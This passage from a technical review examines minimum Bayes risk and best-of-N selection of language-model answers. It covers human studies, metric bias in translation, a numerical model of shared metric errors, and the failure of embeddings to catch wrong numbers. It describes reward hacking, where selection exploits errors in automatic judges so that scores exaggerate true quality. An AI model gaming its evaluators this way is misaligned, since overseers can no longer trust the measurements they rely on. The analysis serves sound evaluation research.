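Prometheus and GPT-4o could share biases. The guide given to Prometheus lists the same six criteria that the standard MT-Bench instructions give to GPT-4o, from helpfulness to level of detail. To check for shared bias, Wu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each judge's MBR scores and GPT-4o's scores for one Llama model. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, which they took to suggest that the judges were not overly biased towards GPT-4o. But a low correlation across all candidates does not rule out a shared bias among the highest-scoring ones, and selection returns only those.

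They also asked four volunteers to compare answers without knowing their origin, with 60 comparisons per experiment. The first two rows of the table cover selection from 30 samples of Llama-2-70B. The last two compare a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on pairs that the Prometheus judge selected with the same model before that training.

| Comparison | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
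| MBR against greedy decoding | 30.0% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| BoN against greedy decoding | 21.7% | 60.0% | 18.3% |
| Trained on MBR pairs against untrained | 46.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Trained on BoN pairs against untrained | 33.3% | 55.0% | 11.7% |

In the first row, MBR won 18 comparisons and lost 10. If people had no preference between the two methods, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The result is in the same direction as GPT-4o's verdict but weak evidence by itself. The training results are much clearer, with 28 wins and 6 losses for MBR. The volunteers never compared MBR directly with BoN.

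The human study makes it unlikely that the training gains are entirely an artefact of the automatic judge. Wu and colleagues say that it rules out reward hacking in their experiments, but that is too strong a conclusion from 60 comparisons, more than half of which were draws for selection.

In the training experiment, the model generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO training. This process ran three times, with each new round sampling from the newly trained model. The 13-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3% with MBR pairs and to 12.8% with BoN pairs. The final MBR-trained model, generating a single answer per prompt, did better than the original model with MBR decoding, which scored 13.6%.

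Errors in the utility function can also build up over repeated training. With ROUGE as the utility, training produced no substantial gains, and performance fell in the third round. Even with Prometheus, the models' answers got longer in every round. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so the longer answers probably contained useful detail, but an operator who kept training with the same judge would need to check that this remained true.

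These results support Jinnai and colleagues' finding that consensus can improve preference data. They do not replicate it, because the judge both measures quality and compares answers, and there is no separate reward model.

### When a metric both selects and evaluates

Machine translation has the longest record of human evaluation for MBR decoding, often with a neural metric such as COMET or MetricX as the utility. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people preferred translations chosen with such metrics to those from greedy decoding. MBR decoding does therefore improve translations, though by less than the metric scores suggest.

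In the comparison by Kovacs and colleagues, translations scored highest on the metric used to choose them. They call this metric bias and describe it as a possible case of reward hacking. The metrics also overestimated the quality of MBR translations compared with human ratings. The cause is the same winner's curse that affects best-of-N (BoN), with the metric in place of the reward model.

Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one used to choose them does not solve the problem. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics also overestimated the quality of translations chosen with other neural metrics. Such metrics are often trained on similar human ratings and built from similar language models, so they are likely to share errors.

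A simple normal model illustrates how large the exaggeration can be. True quality has variance 1. Three metrics, A, B and C, each add an error with variance 1, half of which comes from an error shared by all three metrics and half from an error specific to each. The operator draws 128 candidates and picks the one with the highest score, treating a candidate's average utility as its score on the metric. The table gives the expected improvement over a random candidate, in standard deviations of true quality.

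| Candidate chosen by | According to A | According to B | According to C | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of A and B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

When metric A is used for selection, it measures twice the true improvement. Metrics B and C are not used for selection, but they still measure one and a half times the true improvement because they share some of A's errors.

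The tests of MBR-BoN could exaggerate its gains in the same way if Eurus shares errors with the embedding model or the proxy.

### Combining several metrics

The second row of the table shows the usual remedy, which is to average metrics A and B. An answer that exploits a weakness of A will not necessarily score well on B, so averaging reduces the errors specific to each. True improvement rises from 1.8 to 2.0. With an unlimited number of such metrics it would reach only 2.1, because averaging cannot remove the error they all share.

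Kovacs and colleagues tested this remedy with human raters, who judged translations to be better when MBR decoding used an ensemble of metrics rather than a single metric. Their ratings are stronger evidence than a higher automatic score, which the ensemble could have achieved just by exploiting more metrics at once.

Ensembles make automatic evaluation harder because every metric added to the ensemble leaves one fewer for evaluation. In the example, B was a partly independent check on A until the operator used B for selection, after which both metrics exaggerated the improvement by the same amount. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) addresses this problem, which it calls metric interference.

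Metrics on different scales cannot simply be added, for the same reason that β depends on the reward model. One solution is to rank the candidates by each metric and average the ranks. This prevents a single extreme score from deciding the outcome, but it ignores how far apart the scores are, so a tiny lead over the next candidate counts as much as a large one.

MBR-BoN is an ensemble of two scores, the proxy reward and the average similarity. They are probably less alike than two translation metrics, since a reward model is trained on human preferences and a sentence encoder on pairs of related texts. This helps because they are less likely to overrate the same answers. But average cosine similarity is a much weaker measure of quality than a good translation metric, so adding it to the reward can also do more harm.

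### Differences that an embedding may miss

The errors a metric misses matter as much as its biases. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), whom Kovacs and colleagues cite, used MBR decoding to show that COMET is insensitive to wrong numbers and names.

Suppose that a news report mentions 23 injured people. Of 100 sampled translations, 70 give the number correctly and 30 give various other numbers. With a utility that compares only the numbers, MBR decoding would always choose a translation that says 23. If the utility ignores numbers, and translations with wrong numbers are otherwise just as good, MBR decoding returns a wrong number about 30% of the time.

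Embedding similarity could fail in the same way. Suppose that 90% of the answers to a question give the right dose of a medicine, 10% give a wrong one, and the answers are otherwise identical. If the cosine between the two versions is 0.98, the average cosine is 0.998 for the right version and 0.982 for the wrong one. At β = 2, this difference of 0.016 is equivalent to about 0.03 reward points. If the utility were instead 1 for matching doses and 0 otherwise, the difference would be 0.8, equivalent to 1.6 reward points.

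Suppose another answer gives the right dose but in a table, and has a cosine of 0.85 to all the others. In a large pool, its average cosine is about 0.13 below that of the wrong version, so the consensus term scores it 0.26 reward points lower. The term would penalise an unusual layout about eight times as heavily as a wrong dose. The reward model could still correct this if it detected the error, but operators need a large β mainly when the reward model is weak.

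These cosines are assumptions, and neither Jinnai and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested answers that differed only in a number or a negation. The closest evidence is the poor result with SFR-Embedder. Wu and colleagues suggest that embedding models learn to distinguish texts at a high level and cannot detect small differences between similar answers, and 30 samples drawn at a low temperature differ mostly in small ways.

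The choice of embedding model also matters. Wu and colleagues tried two more embedders on two of the Llama models. NVEmbed lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.5 points relative to greedy decoding, while Nomic raised it by 1.6, close to the 1.85-point gain from ROUGE. They did not test the MPNet encoder used in the MBR-BoN experiments.

Their results also bear on whether MBR-BoN benefits from a length bias in Eurus. MBR decoding with SFR-Embedder chose much longer answers than greedy decoding or MBR with Prometheus. It did worse than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, but slightly better on MT-Bench, which does not. If MPNet similarity also favours long answers, MBR-BoN is more likely to benefit from such a bias.

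Because MBR-BoN accepts any utility, an operator could supplement cosine similarity with a check on numbers, names and negations, or use a judge that compares the claims in two answers. Human evaluations of translation suggest that such a combination would work better than a single measure. It would still need human evaluation on answers where the reward model is known to make mistakes.
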